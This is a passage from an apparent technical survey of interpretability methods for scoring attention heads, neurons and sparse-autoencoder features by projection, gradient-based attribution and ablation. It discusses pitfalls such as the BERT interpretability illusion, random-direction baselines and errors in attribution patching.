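| Neuron | The neuron's input weights | The component pushes the neuron's activation up |
| Word | The word's row in the matrix that produces the logits | The component raises the word's logit, a use that the next section covers |

The first two sources need labeled texts, and they pick up any difference between the two sets. If the French examples are all news articles and the English ones all come from novels, the direction will mix language with genre. Some concepts also have no obvious opposite. To get a direction for reasoning, *From Concepts to Components* averaged the model's vectors on 100 math problems and subtracted nothing. Such an average also includes whatever the model's vectors have in common across all texts.

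An SAE feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The SAE computes the feature's activation by projecting the model's activation onto the encoder vector, adding a constant and applying a nonlinear function. The decoder vector is the direction the feature adds when the SAE reconstructs the model's activation. Studies of what a component writes usually use the decoder vector.

The directions for neurons and words come from the model's own weights, so they need no labeled texts. The model also uses these directions in its computation. Apart from the normalization that most models apply first, a head whose output has a dot product of 2 with a neuron's input weights raises that neuron's input by 2.

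### Scoring heads by the neuron they switch on

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used neurons' input weights to find out what attention heads respond to. They looked for "next-token neurons". The output weights of such a neuron closely match the vector of one word, so the neuron promotes that word when it fires. In GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 best matches in each of the last five layers. They then ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most.

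For a head with output h and a neuron with input weights e, the score is

A = h·e,

or zero if the head comes in a later layer than the neuron. On each prompt, a head counts as active if its score is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Because this threshold depends on the other heads' scores, the same dot product can count as active on one prompt and inactive on another.

Neo and colleagues kept heads that were active on 25% to 75% of a neuron's top prompts, so they could compare prompts where a head was active with prompts where it was not. One head helped activate the "as" neuron after "will be available as early" but not after "other kinds of work, such". For the "number" neuron, one head was active for rankings ("peaked at number one") and another for identification ("passport number").

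To check such descriptions at scale, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description from the active and inactive prompts, then use it to classify ten new prompts. Their explanation score averages the share of GPT-4's "active" labels that were correct and the share of its "inactive" labels that were correct. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and the mean for GPT-2 Large was 0.575. Scores were higher than for heads paired with randomly chosen neurons, but most of the heads' behavior remained unexplained. GPT-4 did particularly badly on heads that responded to repeated phrases, as induction heads do, because each prompt repeated a different phrase. In a separate check, setting a head's output to zero lowered the probability of the neuron's word more on active prompts than on inactive ones, although the drops were small.

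### Scoring heads by a concept

The cosine score in *From Concepts to Components* is part of a method called Scalable Attention Module Discovery, which looks for the heads that write a given concept. Let v be the concept's vector, P a set of texts that contain the concept, and h(p) a head's output on text p. The head's score is

(1/|P|) Σₚ cos(h(p), v),

and the heads with the highest scores form the concept's "module". A later section discusses the choice of cosine over the dot product. The average ranks heads. To rank texts for one head, a researcher would use the individual cosines.

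For the concept "French" in Gemma-2-2B, the direction was the decoder vector of an SAE feature. The texts were roughly 100 prompts that activated the feature at more than 80% of its maximum. Five of the model's 208 heads clearly stood out, all in the later layers. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' outputs, the share of French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the SAE feature itself lowered the share to 3.98% at best.

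The modules for other concepts had 3 to 10 heads. Strengthening the five "reasoning" heads raised accuracy on grade-school math from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma-7B. Reversing the "San Francisco" heads made the model list New York and London among the cities of California, a wider effect than the label suggests. The researchers suspect that the SAE feature covered more than one concept, which would mean that a head can align well with a poorly labeled direction.

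The direction may also come from a different layer than the head. When the researchers compute v from sets of texts, they typically do so at the last token in the final layer, then compare v with heads throughout the model. This comparison assumes that a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer.

### Scoring pairs of tokens

Both of these methods score what a head writes. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead score why a head attends from one token to another. Before the softmax that produces attention weights, the head computes

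x_d · Ω x_s,

where x_d is the vector of the attending token, x_s that of the token it may attend to, and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. The researchers first identify a direction p in x_d that helps to cause the head's attention on a particular prompt. They derive the candidates from the singular vectors of Ω, which a later section covers. They then pair p with the unit vector q that produces the largest p·Ωq, which is Ωᵀp divided by its length. The score of a token pair is

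(x_d·p)(q·x_s).

For a fixed p, this equals the contribution that the p part of x_d makes to the attention score, divided by a constant, so ranking pairs by either quantity gives the same order.

The score is the product of the two projections, so both need to be sizable for it to be high. Projections of 2 and 3 give 6, while 6 and 0.1 give only 0.6. Projections of −2 and −3 also give 6, so the top examples can mix two opposite patterns. A high score does not guarantee a high attention weight, because a third token may score higher.

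To interpret p and q, Franco and colleagues score token pairs in the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, cut into passages of 32 tokens. They mark the two tokens in each of the 40 highest-scoring passages and ask a language model for one short description. They give a second model the top 20 of these passages mixed with 20 random ones, in batches of ten, and it labels each passage as fitting the description or not. They count a pair of directions as interpretable if the second model labels top passages as fitting significantly more often than random ones, after a correction for the thousands of tests.

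By this standard, 63% of the pairs were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, compared with 0.76 for SAE features in earlier work. The test is fairly lenient, because the 20 top passages are among the 40 that the first model used to write the description. It shows that the description fits those passages better than random text, but not that it would fit new passages that score highly on the same directions.

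Top passages can be very different from the prompt of interest. On a prompt about Jack and Kelly, for example, a GPT-2 head attended to "Kelly" partly because of a pair of directions that the interpreting model described as "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". Most of the top passages shown for that pair of directions were code and mathematical notation, such as "A2" after "A1".

### The objection that researchers find what they look for

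Every vector has a projection onto every direction, so some text always ranks first. If a researcher scores a head along a French direction, the top examples can show when the head writes something French-like, but they can't show whether it writes far more about contract law. In the earlier example, the head's output vector was longest on text A, but its projection was zero.

The objection has less force when the direction comes from the model's weights. A neuron responds to the direction its input weights define, whatever a researcher believes about it, and Franco and colleagues do not name a concept before they look at the examples. But they still choose the head and the prompt, and a person or a language model has to interpret the top examples. If people see a pattern in the top examples of almost any direction, finding a pattern is weak evidence that the direction plays a meaningful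 role in the model.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and recorded the final layer's 768-dimensional vector at the opening [CLS] token. They called each coordinate of this vector a neuron and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset with the highest value.

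For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were questions about the meaning of songs. In a dataset of Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements that began with a date. In a dataset of novels, characters pulled documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and bags. Each list suggested a clear but different interpretation. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

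The researchers also ranked sentences by their projection onto random directions. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences:

| Ten sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top examples for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
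| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random sentences rarely produced patterns, so the patterns were not simply imaginary. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did. The patterns were also about as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along any direction often come from one cluster and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest cluster differs between datasets. Differences between annotators contributed too, as some found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, but removing them did not make the illusion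 disappear. Normalizing the vectors to equal length left the top examples mostly the same.

The study shows that a coherent list of top examples is not enough to establish what a direction represents, but its scope is narrower than its title might suggest. The coordinates of BERT's final vector are not MLP neurons, and there is little reason to expect one coordinate to have more meaning than an arbitrary direction. The study did not test directions derived from labeled texts, SAEs or neurons' input weights.

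### Using several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. Neo and colleagues reply that their method may avoid the illusion because next-token neurons have a known role and the Pile is diverse. For 50 neuron-head pairs, every set of top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and most came from three to five. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron fires most strongly in only one kind of text. A single ranking over a mixed collection is also a weaker test than a separate ranking for each dataset, because one source can supply most of the top examples.

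More recent work suggests that a comparison between datasets should be checked against a comparison between samples from the same dataset. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B on the Pile, general web text, Wikipedia and code. One language model described each feature from its activating examples, and the researchers scored how well another model could use the description to tell activating passages from random ones. They measured the share of variation in these scores that reflected stable differences between features, where 1 would mean that every feature kept its score. The share was 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus when the dataset changed. It was only 0.18 and 0.07, respectively, when new examples came from the same dataset.

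If two samples from one dataset disagree this much, a disagreement between two datasets could be noise. It could also be real, since a feature for programming syntax should behave differently on code and on Wikipedia. But even for the Pile and general web text, which are similar, the ten features with the best descriptions on each overlapped less than chance would predict when descriptions were scored by predicting activations token by token. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how well descriptions score, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues asked whether the pattern itself changes. The descriptions stayed much alike by automatic measures of similarity, even when their scores varied.

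### Comparing with random directions

Another safeguard is to repeat the analysis with random directions and check whether the chosen direction does better. Researchers need such safeguards for models other than BERT, too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists the BERT illusion alongside studies in which interpretability methods produced explanations even for random networks.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied this test to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each feature from up to 15 top examples, and a second model used the description to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.88 for SAEs whose decoder vectors had to stay close to their random starting values.

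The result is weaker evidence against trained directions than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which lets a vector turn by up to 37 degrees. The encoder vectors, which determine which texts activate a feature, could also change freely. In another version, Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder vectors at random values, which is closer to what Bolukbasi and colleagues did. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7. Training the encoder directions therefore seems to matter a good deal, although some random ones still get convincing descriptions.

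Random baselines can also fail. A common method draws random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson found that one dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's activations, so nearly all such directions pointed along it. The 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between two of them was 0.995, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. A real direction cannot score clearly above a baseline that high. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance before drawing the directions largely fixes the problem.

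The test also failed at the token where OLMo-3 is about to begin its answer, and rescaling did not fix this. There, directions related to morality projected less strongly onto the space of other moral directions (0.40 to 0.47) than the random baseline did (0.557). Activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so even random directions overlap a lot. A researcher who tested only an unknown direction would have concluded that it was unrelated to morality. Including a direction already known to be related to morality shows that the test can't distinguish moral directions from unrelated ones at this token.

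### Looking beyond the top examples

Top examples cover only the extreme end of a component's scores, and several recent studies also sample weaker ones. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activating examples into four equal groups by strength and takes five from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes descriptions from up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter, and tests the descriptions on separate articles. Its harder test uses passages where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active, which a vague description would wrongly match.

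How the activation range is divided affects which examples are used to test a description. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses examples from four bands of equal width. If 90 of a feature's 100 activations lie between 0 and 1 and the other ten between 1 and 8, the strongest quarter by count contains 15 activations below 1, while the top band by width contains only those above 6. Groups of equal size show what a feature usually does, while bands of equal width ensure that both strong and moderate activations appear.

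Descriptions of SAE features written from top-activating examples also fit weaker activations reasonably well. Korznikov and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.90 in distinguishing passages that activated the features at varying strengths from inactive passages. The inactive passages were random, however, so the classifier rarely had to make a fine distinction.

Unlike an SAE feature's activation, a raw projection can be negative and is rarely exactly zero. To cover the full range, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted all the sentences in a dataset into five equal groups by their projection and counted how often a given word occurred in each. The word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word combinations within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets. If the order were random, the figure would be 1.7% for one dataset and practically zero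 for all four. Some directions in BERT therefore correspond to the same words in all four datasets, including pronouns and common verbs. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that lists of top examples can hide such directions, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and the top ten sentences may share a different one.

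## Attribution to the model's prediction

Projection requires a researcher to choose a direction in advance. In attribution, the rest of the model determines the direction, because the method estimates how a component's output affects the prediction on a particular text. By this definition, a head is active if it changes the probability of the predicted word. It is inactive if later layers do not use its output, even if the output vector is long, as on text A in the earlier example.

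This definition fits the usual reason for studying a component, which is to explain what the model does. Activation defined this way also takes little compute to calculate. Removing a component and running the model again measures its effect directly, but this requires one run per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives an estimate for all of them.

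### Gradient times output

Suppose that a dial m multiplies a component's output h. At m = 1 the model runs normally, and at m = 0 the component is gone. If y is the output of interest and g is its gradient with respect to h, the chain rule gives the rate at which y changes as the dial turns:

dy/dm = g·h at m = 1.

If y kept changing at this rate all the way down to m = 0, removing the component would lower y by exactly g·h. This gives the estimate

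y(h) − y(0) ≈ g·h.

The estimate is exact when y is linear in h. Otherwise, it leaves out higher-order terms of the Taylor series, starting with −½ hᵀHh, where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes with h. For instance, if h is the single number 3 and y = h², the gradient is 6 and the estimate is 18. Removing the component actually lowers y by 9, and the second term, −9, accounts for the difference.

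The dot product g·(h − h₀) estimates the effect of replacing h with another vector h₀. When h₀ comes from a second prompt, researchers call this method attribution patching. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total to compute the estimates for all components.

The derivation also gives an estimate of the effect of removing the component at every token position, which is the sum of gᵢ·hᵢ over all positions i. Taking the maximum over positions would instead estimate the largest effect of removing the component at a single position.

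### Direct logit attribution

Let x be the final residual stream and w the target word's row in the matrix that produces the logits. If we ignore the normalization that comes first, the word's logit is w·x. Like a projection, it splits into one term per component:

w·x = w·h₁ + w·h₂ + ….

Each term is a component's direct logit attribution. This is the special case of g·h in which the component affects the logit only through the residual stream, not through later components, so the gradient is w.

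The same arithmetic also gives the contribution of a single source token. In the notation used earlier, token j contributes w·(aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ) through a head at position i. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits the next word's logit by head and source token, then adds up the contributions from two parts of the prompt.

Direct logit attribution keeps the sign, which the norm discards. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used it on a model that fills a grid with digits, as in Sudoku. One head attended to a group of neighboring columns. If a column already contained a digit, the head lowered that digit's logit for every cell in the column and slightly raised it in the group's other columns. If the digit was missing, the head raised its logit throughout the column.

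Normalization complicates this picture. Most models divide the final residual stream by a measure of its length before computing the logits, and many also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which one can absorb into w. Suppose that w is (1, 0) and that two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4). The residual stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the normalized logit is 3/5 = 0.6. There are several ways to divide the credit:

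| Method | Component that writes (3, 0) | Component that writes (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore normalization | 3 | 0 |
| Divide by the length, held fixed at 5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Gradient through the normalization | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| Measured effect of removal | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The second component writes nothing along w, yet removing it raises the logit from 0.6 to 1 because the residual stream becomes shorter. Only the gradient captures this effect, but it underestimates the first component. The gradient scores of all components always add up to zero, because scaling the whole residual stream does not change the normalized vector. Holding the length fixed gives scores that add up to the logit.

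*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives the version with the gradient, then drops the normalization, which leaves w·h. Dropping the normalization instead of holding the length fixed doesn't change how components rank on one text, since they all share the same length. But the length varies across texts, so ignoring it can change a component's top examples.

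A larger omission is a component's effect through later components. The heads that Neo and colleagues studied work by activating a neuron in a later layer, and a head that did nothing else could have a direct logit attribution of zero. Early heads have the most layers after them. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* also derives a variant that corrects a bias against early heads, using a trained map from earlier layers' vectors to the final layer.

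### Scoring the importance of heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used the full gradient to decide which heads a model can do without. Their output of interest was the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, which works like the dial above, and defined the head's importance as

I = average over texts of |Σᵢ gᵢ·hᵢ|.

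They describe the absolute value as "crucial". Without it, a head that lowers the loss by 2 on half of the texts and raises it by 2 on the other half would have an importance of 0 instead of 2. But the absolute value also removes the sign, so the importance I no longer shows whether a head helps or hurts. Contributions at different positions in the same text can still cancel, because the sum over positions comes before the absolute value.

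Michel and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer and removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. They could remove 20% of the heads from an English-to-French translation model, and 40% from a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another, without noticeably harming performance. Removing more caused performance to fall sharply.

Ranking heads by I also gave better results than ranking them by how much the test score changed when each was removed alone, possibly because most of those changes were too small to measure reliably. In one part of the translation model, only 8 of the 96 heads had a statistically significant effect when removed alone, and for four of those 8, removal improved the translations.

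*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much removing several heads can raise the loss. The limit's main term is the sum of the heads' importance scores, and a second term depends on the sizes of the output matrix and the heads' outputs. The paper also notes that a head with focused attention and one with diffuse attention can have similar importance if their outputs are comparable.

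The score is still in use. JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, trained a transformer with 48 heads on each of 40 datasets of spreadsheet-like data. They removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads, which gave 160 cases, and compared three orders of removal. Removing the least important heads first preserved accuracy best in 116 cases (72.5%), random removal in 33, and removing the most important first in 11. The score is therefore informative, although random removal worked best in about a fifth of the cases. The important heads also differed considerably between datasets, so a head's importance describes its use on particular data.

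### Choosing examples by relevance

These scores rank heads. Research on image classifiers offers the most developed case for using attribution to choose the examples that people read. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a prediction among the parts of a network. It starts with an amount of relevance at a chosen output, such as the class "dog", and passes it backward. If unit i supplies zᵢⱼ of unit j's total input zⱼ, it receives the share

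Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ,

and its own relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units it feeds. No relevance is lost or created on the way.

During the backward pass, Concept Relevance Propagation passes on only the relevance of selected channels at a chosen layer. A channel is the set of outputs that one image filter produces across all positions. If the selected channel detects fur, the resulting heatmap shows which pixels contributed to the prediction "dog" through that channel.

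A channel produces many numbers per image, just as a head does per text, so Achtibat and colleagues also needed a rule for combining positions. They compare four ways to score an image for a channel:

| Quantity | Sum over positions | Maximum over positions |
|---|---|---|
| Activation z | Σᵢ zᵢ | maxᵢ zᵢ |
| Relevance R for a chosen class | Σᵢ Rᵢ | maxᵢ Rᵢ |

Activation and relevance can rank images differently. Suppose that a later unit computes x₁ − x₂ and outputs zero if the result is negative. On one image, x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 6, so the unit outputs zero and x₁ has no relevance. On another, x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, so the unit outputs 2. If the relevance at the unit is also 2, x₁ receives (3/2) × 2 = 3 and x₂ receives −1. The second image therefore ranks higher for x₁ by relevance, although x₁ has a higher activation on the first. Relevance equals gradient times activation in this example,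 but not in general, because Achtibat and colleagues used modified rules for some layers of real networks.

Their main example uses VGG-16, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet photos. On a picture of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a band across the middle that contained a watermark, and several filters responded there. The images with the highest activation suggested that these filters detect white strokes; for filter 361, they included spider webs and whiskers. The images with the highest relevance mostly showed written characters. The researchers then examined filter 361 in other classes and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The network was using these watermarks as evidence for those classes.

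The activation examples were still correct, because the network also used filter 361 to recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Relevance showed which of the patterns that activate the filter mattered most for the network's answers on this dataset. When the researchers set the 20 most relevant filters to zero, the network's confidence in "safe" fell, but it could still recognize the class from other features.

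Another channel responded most strongly to brightly colored vehicles, bananas and artichokes, but it was most relevant to the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. On the top alligator image, it was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. On the ambulance image with the highest activation, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%.

Relevance can also distinguish filters that look redundant. Four filters in a later layer responded similarly to pictures of buttons. For the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and a filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly the opposite. The fourth filter had little relevance for either class but was relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

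In VGG-16, the images selected by summed activation and by summed relevance overlapped by less than 30% on average across layers. Switching between sum and maximum changed the selection less for relevance than for activation. For one channel, maximum activation selected dogs' legs, while the other three rules selected maritime scenes. For another, summed activation selected round orange shapes, while the other three rules selected bow ties and neckties. When rules agree, the answer depends less on an arbitrary choice between them, though it may still be wrong.

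Achtibat and colleagues also ran a user study with 25 people per group. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction.

| Explanation shown | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept heatmaps with examples chosen by relevance | 89.1% | 72.6% |
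| Grad-CAM (a heatmap method) | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The new method plainly helped, even though participants rated its explanations as the least clear. But its group saw a separate heatmap for each concept along with example images, while the other groups saw a single heatmap. No group saw the same heatmaps with examples chosen by activation, so the study cannot show how much the ranking rule contributed.

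*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) applies the idea to generated images. To show what a neuron detects, it generates an image whose activations in earlier layers match those of real photos. For a neuron that detects ears, one earlier channel responded strongly to the ears and another to the background, but only the first was relevant to the neuron. Multiplying activations by relevance before matching them kept such background patterns out of the generated image.

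### Gradients in sparse autoencoders

Two studies use gradients in sparse autoencoders, where the usual activation score measures only how strongly a feature is present. To show why that score might not be enough, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, first added random vectors to the outputs of GPT-2's MLP blocks and measured the change in loss. The change correlated only weakly with the length of the added vector and varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. The gradient estimate predicted the change better, especially for small vectors and later layers.

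They then changed how an SAE selects its features. A standard "TopK" SAE computes a value zᵢ for each feature and keeps the k highest. Their gradient SAE, or g-SAE, keeps the k features with the highest

zᵢ + β zᵢ |g·dᵢ|,

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, g is the gradient of the loss and β sets the weight of the second term. Switching off feature i removes zᵢdᵢ from the reconstruction, so zᵢ|g·dᵢ| estimates the size of the resulting change in loss. The gradient affects only which features survive the selection; those that do keep their values zᵢ.

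In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 32 active features per token, 34% of the g-SAE's features were dead (had stopped activating), compared with 43% of the TopK SAE's. Olmo and colleagues also added decoder vectors to the residual stream and measured the probability of the words that each vector most directly promotes. On average, this probability rose more than five times as much with the g-SAE as with the TopK SAE, mainly because fewer of the g-SAE's features had no effect. Three human raters found the two SAEs' features about equally interpretable. These results concern which features an SAE learns, so they support attribution as a training signal more than as a way to rank texts.

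Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, left the SAE unchanged and changed only the score. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies a feature's activation at each token by the gradient of the model's answer and averages over the prompt. They used questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly, removed the highest-scoring features in layer 9, and counted how many answers still matched exactly:

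| Features removed | Chosen by activation | Chosen by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.79% | 80.45% |
| 10 | 91.81% | 51.21% |
| 30 | 75.42% | 37.80% |
| Half the number active at the last token | 53.42% | 30.58% |

Removing the features with the lowest scores left at least 98% of answers unchanged under both methods. Activation alone therefore poorly predicted which features the answer depended on. But the test favors GradSAE, because the gradient estimates how removing a feature would affect the same answer that the researchers then checked.

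In a second, less circular experiment, Shu and colleagues replaced a question's top features with those from another question about the same passage, and counted how often the model answered the other question instead. With ten features, this happened in 7.99% of cases when features were ranked by GradSAE and 4.59% when they were ranked by activation. Using the gradient helped, but the features chosen by either score did not reliably control the answer.

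### The choice of output

A component's attribution is defined only for a chosen output, and changing the output can reverse its sign, as with the button filters. For language models, even the choice between a word's logit and its log-probability matters. If a head raises every logit by 3, its attribution to the target logit is 3, but the probabilities stay the same. Using the difference between two words' logits avoids this problem but requires choosing a second word.

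Log-probability has a different drawback. When a word's logit rises, its log-probability rises 1 − p times as fast, where p is the word's current probability. A head that adds 2 to the word's logit and nothing to the others gets an attribution of about 1 if p is 0.5, but only 0.02 if p is 0.99. Ranking texts by attribution to the loss therefore favors texts where the prediction was uncertain, and can miss those where the head's contribution made it nearly certain.

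### Flat gradients and cancelling effects

A more general form of this problem is saturation, in which the gradient is close to zero although a large change in the input would affect the output. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the first one's score is 8 higher, which gives it an attention weight of 0.9997. Making the scores equal would lower the weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003.

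Kramár and colleagues found that such errors were common for queries and keys in Pythia-12B. To correct them, their method AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. A head's output avoids this error in its own head because it enters the residual stream after that head's attention weights are set, but the error can still occur if the output affects the saturated attention of a later head.

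Kramár and colleagues also describe how cancellation can make the estimate fail. For example, a component might raise the output by 5 directly and lower it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total becomes 0.05, a tenth of the true value. AtP* therefore repeats the estimate with the gradient through each layer blocked in turn and averages the absolute values, so that the two parts do not always cancel. They recommend measuring the effect instead of estimating it for the components that still rank highest.

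Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they took the five components with the largest measured effects and divided their average error by the range of measured effects. This ratio was between 7% and 69%. It was highest on factual questions, where it exceeded 40% in every model.

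On sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest measured effect. The gradient underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who studied only the top 20 in the gradient ranking would have missed it.

Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds, and very little from the component's own nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang therefore add the second-order term from the Taylor series, which takes one more backward pass, or split the change into several small steps and correct each one. The table shows the error on four of the combinations:

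| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

The correction works well on the name task in two models. In Pythia, a single-step correction increased the error because the change was too large, and on facts even five steps barely helped. The size of the second-order term relative to the gradient estimate can also be used to flag unreliable estimates. At the threshold that Zhang and Wang recommend for Pythia-410M, this test flagged 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but only 36% of the components it flagged had badly wrong estimates.

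### Causes that lie downstream

A component's top examples can be misleading even when the score estimates its effect perfectly, because the score g·h depends on the gradient g as well as the component's output h. Suppose a head writes (0, 2) on two texts, and the gradient is (0, 1) on the first and (0, 0.1) on the second. The attributions are 2 and 0.2, although the head's output is the same. If the high-scoring texts are all legal documents, this may be because a later layer uses the head's output only in legal documents, and the head itself may have nothing to do with law.

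Filter 361, for example, may simply detect thin white lines, which later layers combine with other evidence to recognize writing. "White strokes" would then describe what activates the filter, and "written characters" would describe how the network uses it. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest looking at both sets of examples. For a head, researchers can also report g and h separately, or check whether texts with high attribution have an unusual output or only an unusual gradient. A later section compares activation and attribution rankings, including for features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

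## Measured effects of removing a component

Ablation measures the change that attribution estimates. A researcher replaces a component's output, runs the model again and compares the new prediction with the original. By this definition, a component is active on a text if replacing its output changes the model's prediction for that text.

### The case for intervening

A pattern inside a model can accompany a behavior without producing it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this argument to a debate about attention weights. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same predictions. Also in 2019, Serrano and Smith found that removing the highest-weighted tokens often changed little, while removing low-weighted ones sometimes ruined the output. An attention map can therefore seem sensible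 without showing what the model relies on.

Norms and projections have the same limitation. Ablation tests directly whether the rest of the model uses a component's output.

Kadem and Zheng point out that the usual interpretation of an ablation assumes that components work independently. If two heads do the same job, removing only one changes little, so neither looks important, even though removing both changes a lot.

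### Scoring a text by ablation

To score a text for one head, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the text and record the probabilities it gives to every possible next token.
2. Choose a replacement for the head's output: zero, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on another text (resample ablation).
3. Run the model again with the replacement in place, letting later layers respond to it.
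4. Compare the two predictions at each position, then combine the positions into one score, for example by taking the maximum.

The comparison usually uses the loss or the KL divergence. Let p be the original probabilities, q the probabilities after ablation, and t the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of t, so ablation changes it by

ΔL = log p(t) − log q(t).

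The KL divergence compares the whole predictions:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)], summed over all tokens w.

Suppose a model reads "All's fair in love and" and gives "war" a probability of 0.5, "love" 0.3 and everything else 0.2. After ablation, these probabilities are 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The loss on "war" rises by log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22, and the KL divergence is 0.05.

Ranking texts by the change in loss puts those where the head helps most at one end and those where it does most harm at the other. The KL divergence is never negative, so ranking by it mixes the two groups. The KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If ablation halves the probability of the correct token from 0.1% to 0.05% and scales up the other probabilities by the same factor, the loss rises by 0.69 but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002.

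Accuracy is too coarse to measure the effect of removing a component. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on arithmetic and copying tasks. The model got 0% of the arithmetic problems right, so its accuracy could not fall any further. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and its confidence could drop a lot without changing its answer. The log-probability of the correct answer could still vary on both tasks.

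Huang also found an easy-to-repeat mistake in existing code. To remove one head, the code set a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output to zero. The output matrix has already mixed the heads by then, so the slice contains contributions from every head. The correct version zeroes the head's result vector before the output matrix is applied. Across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

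### Direct and total effects

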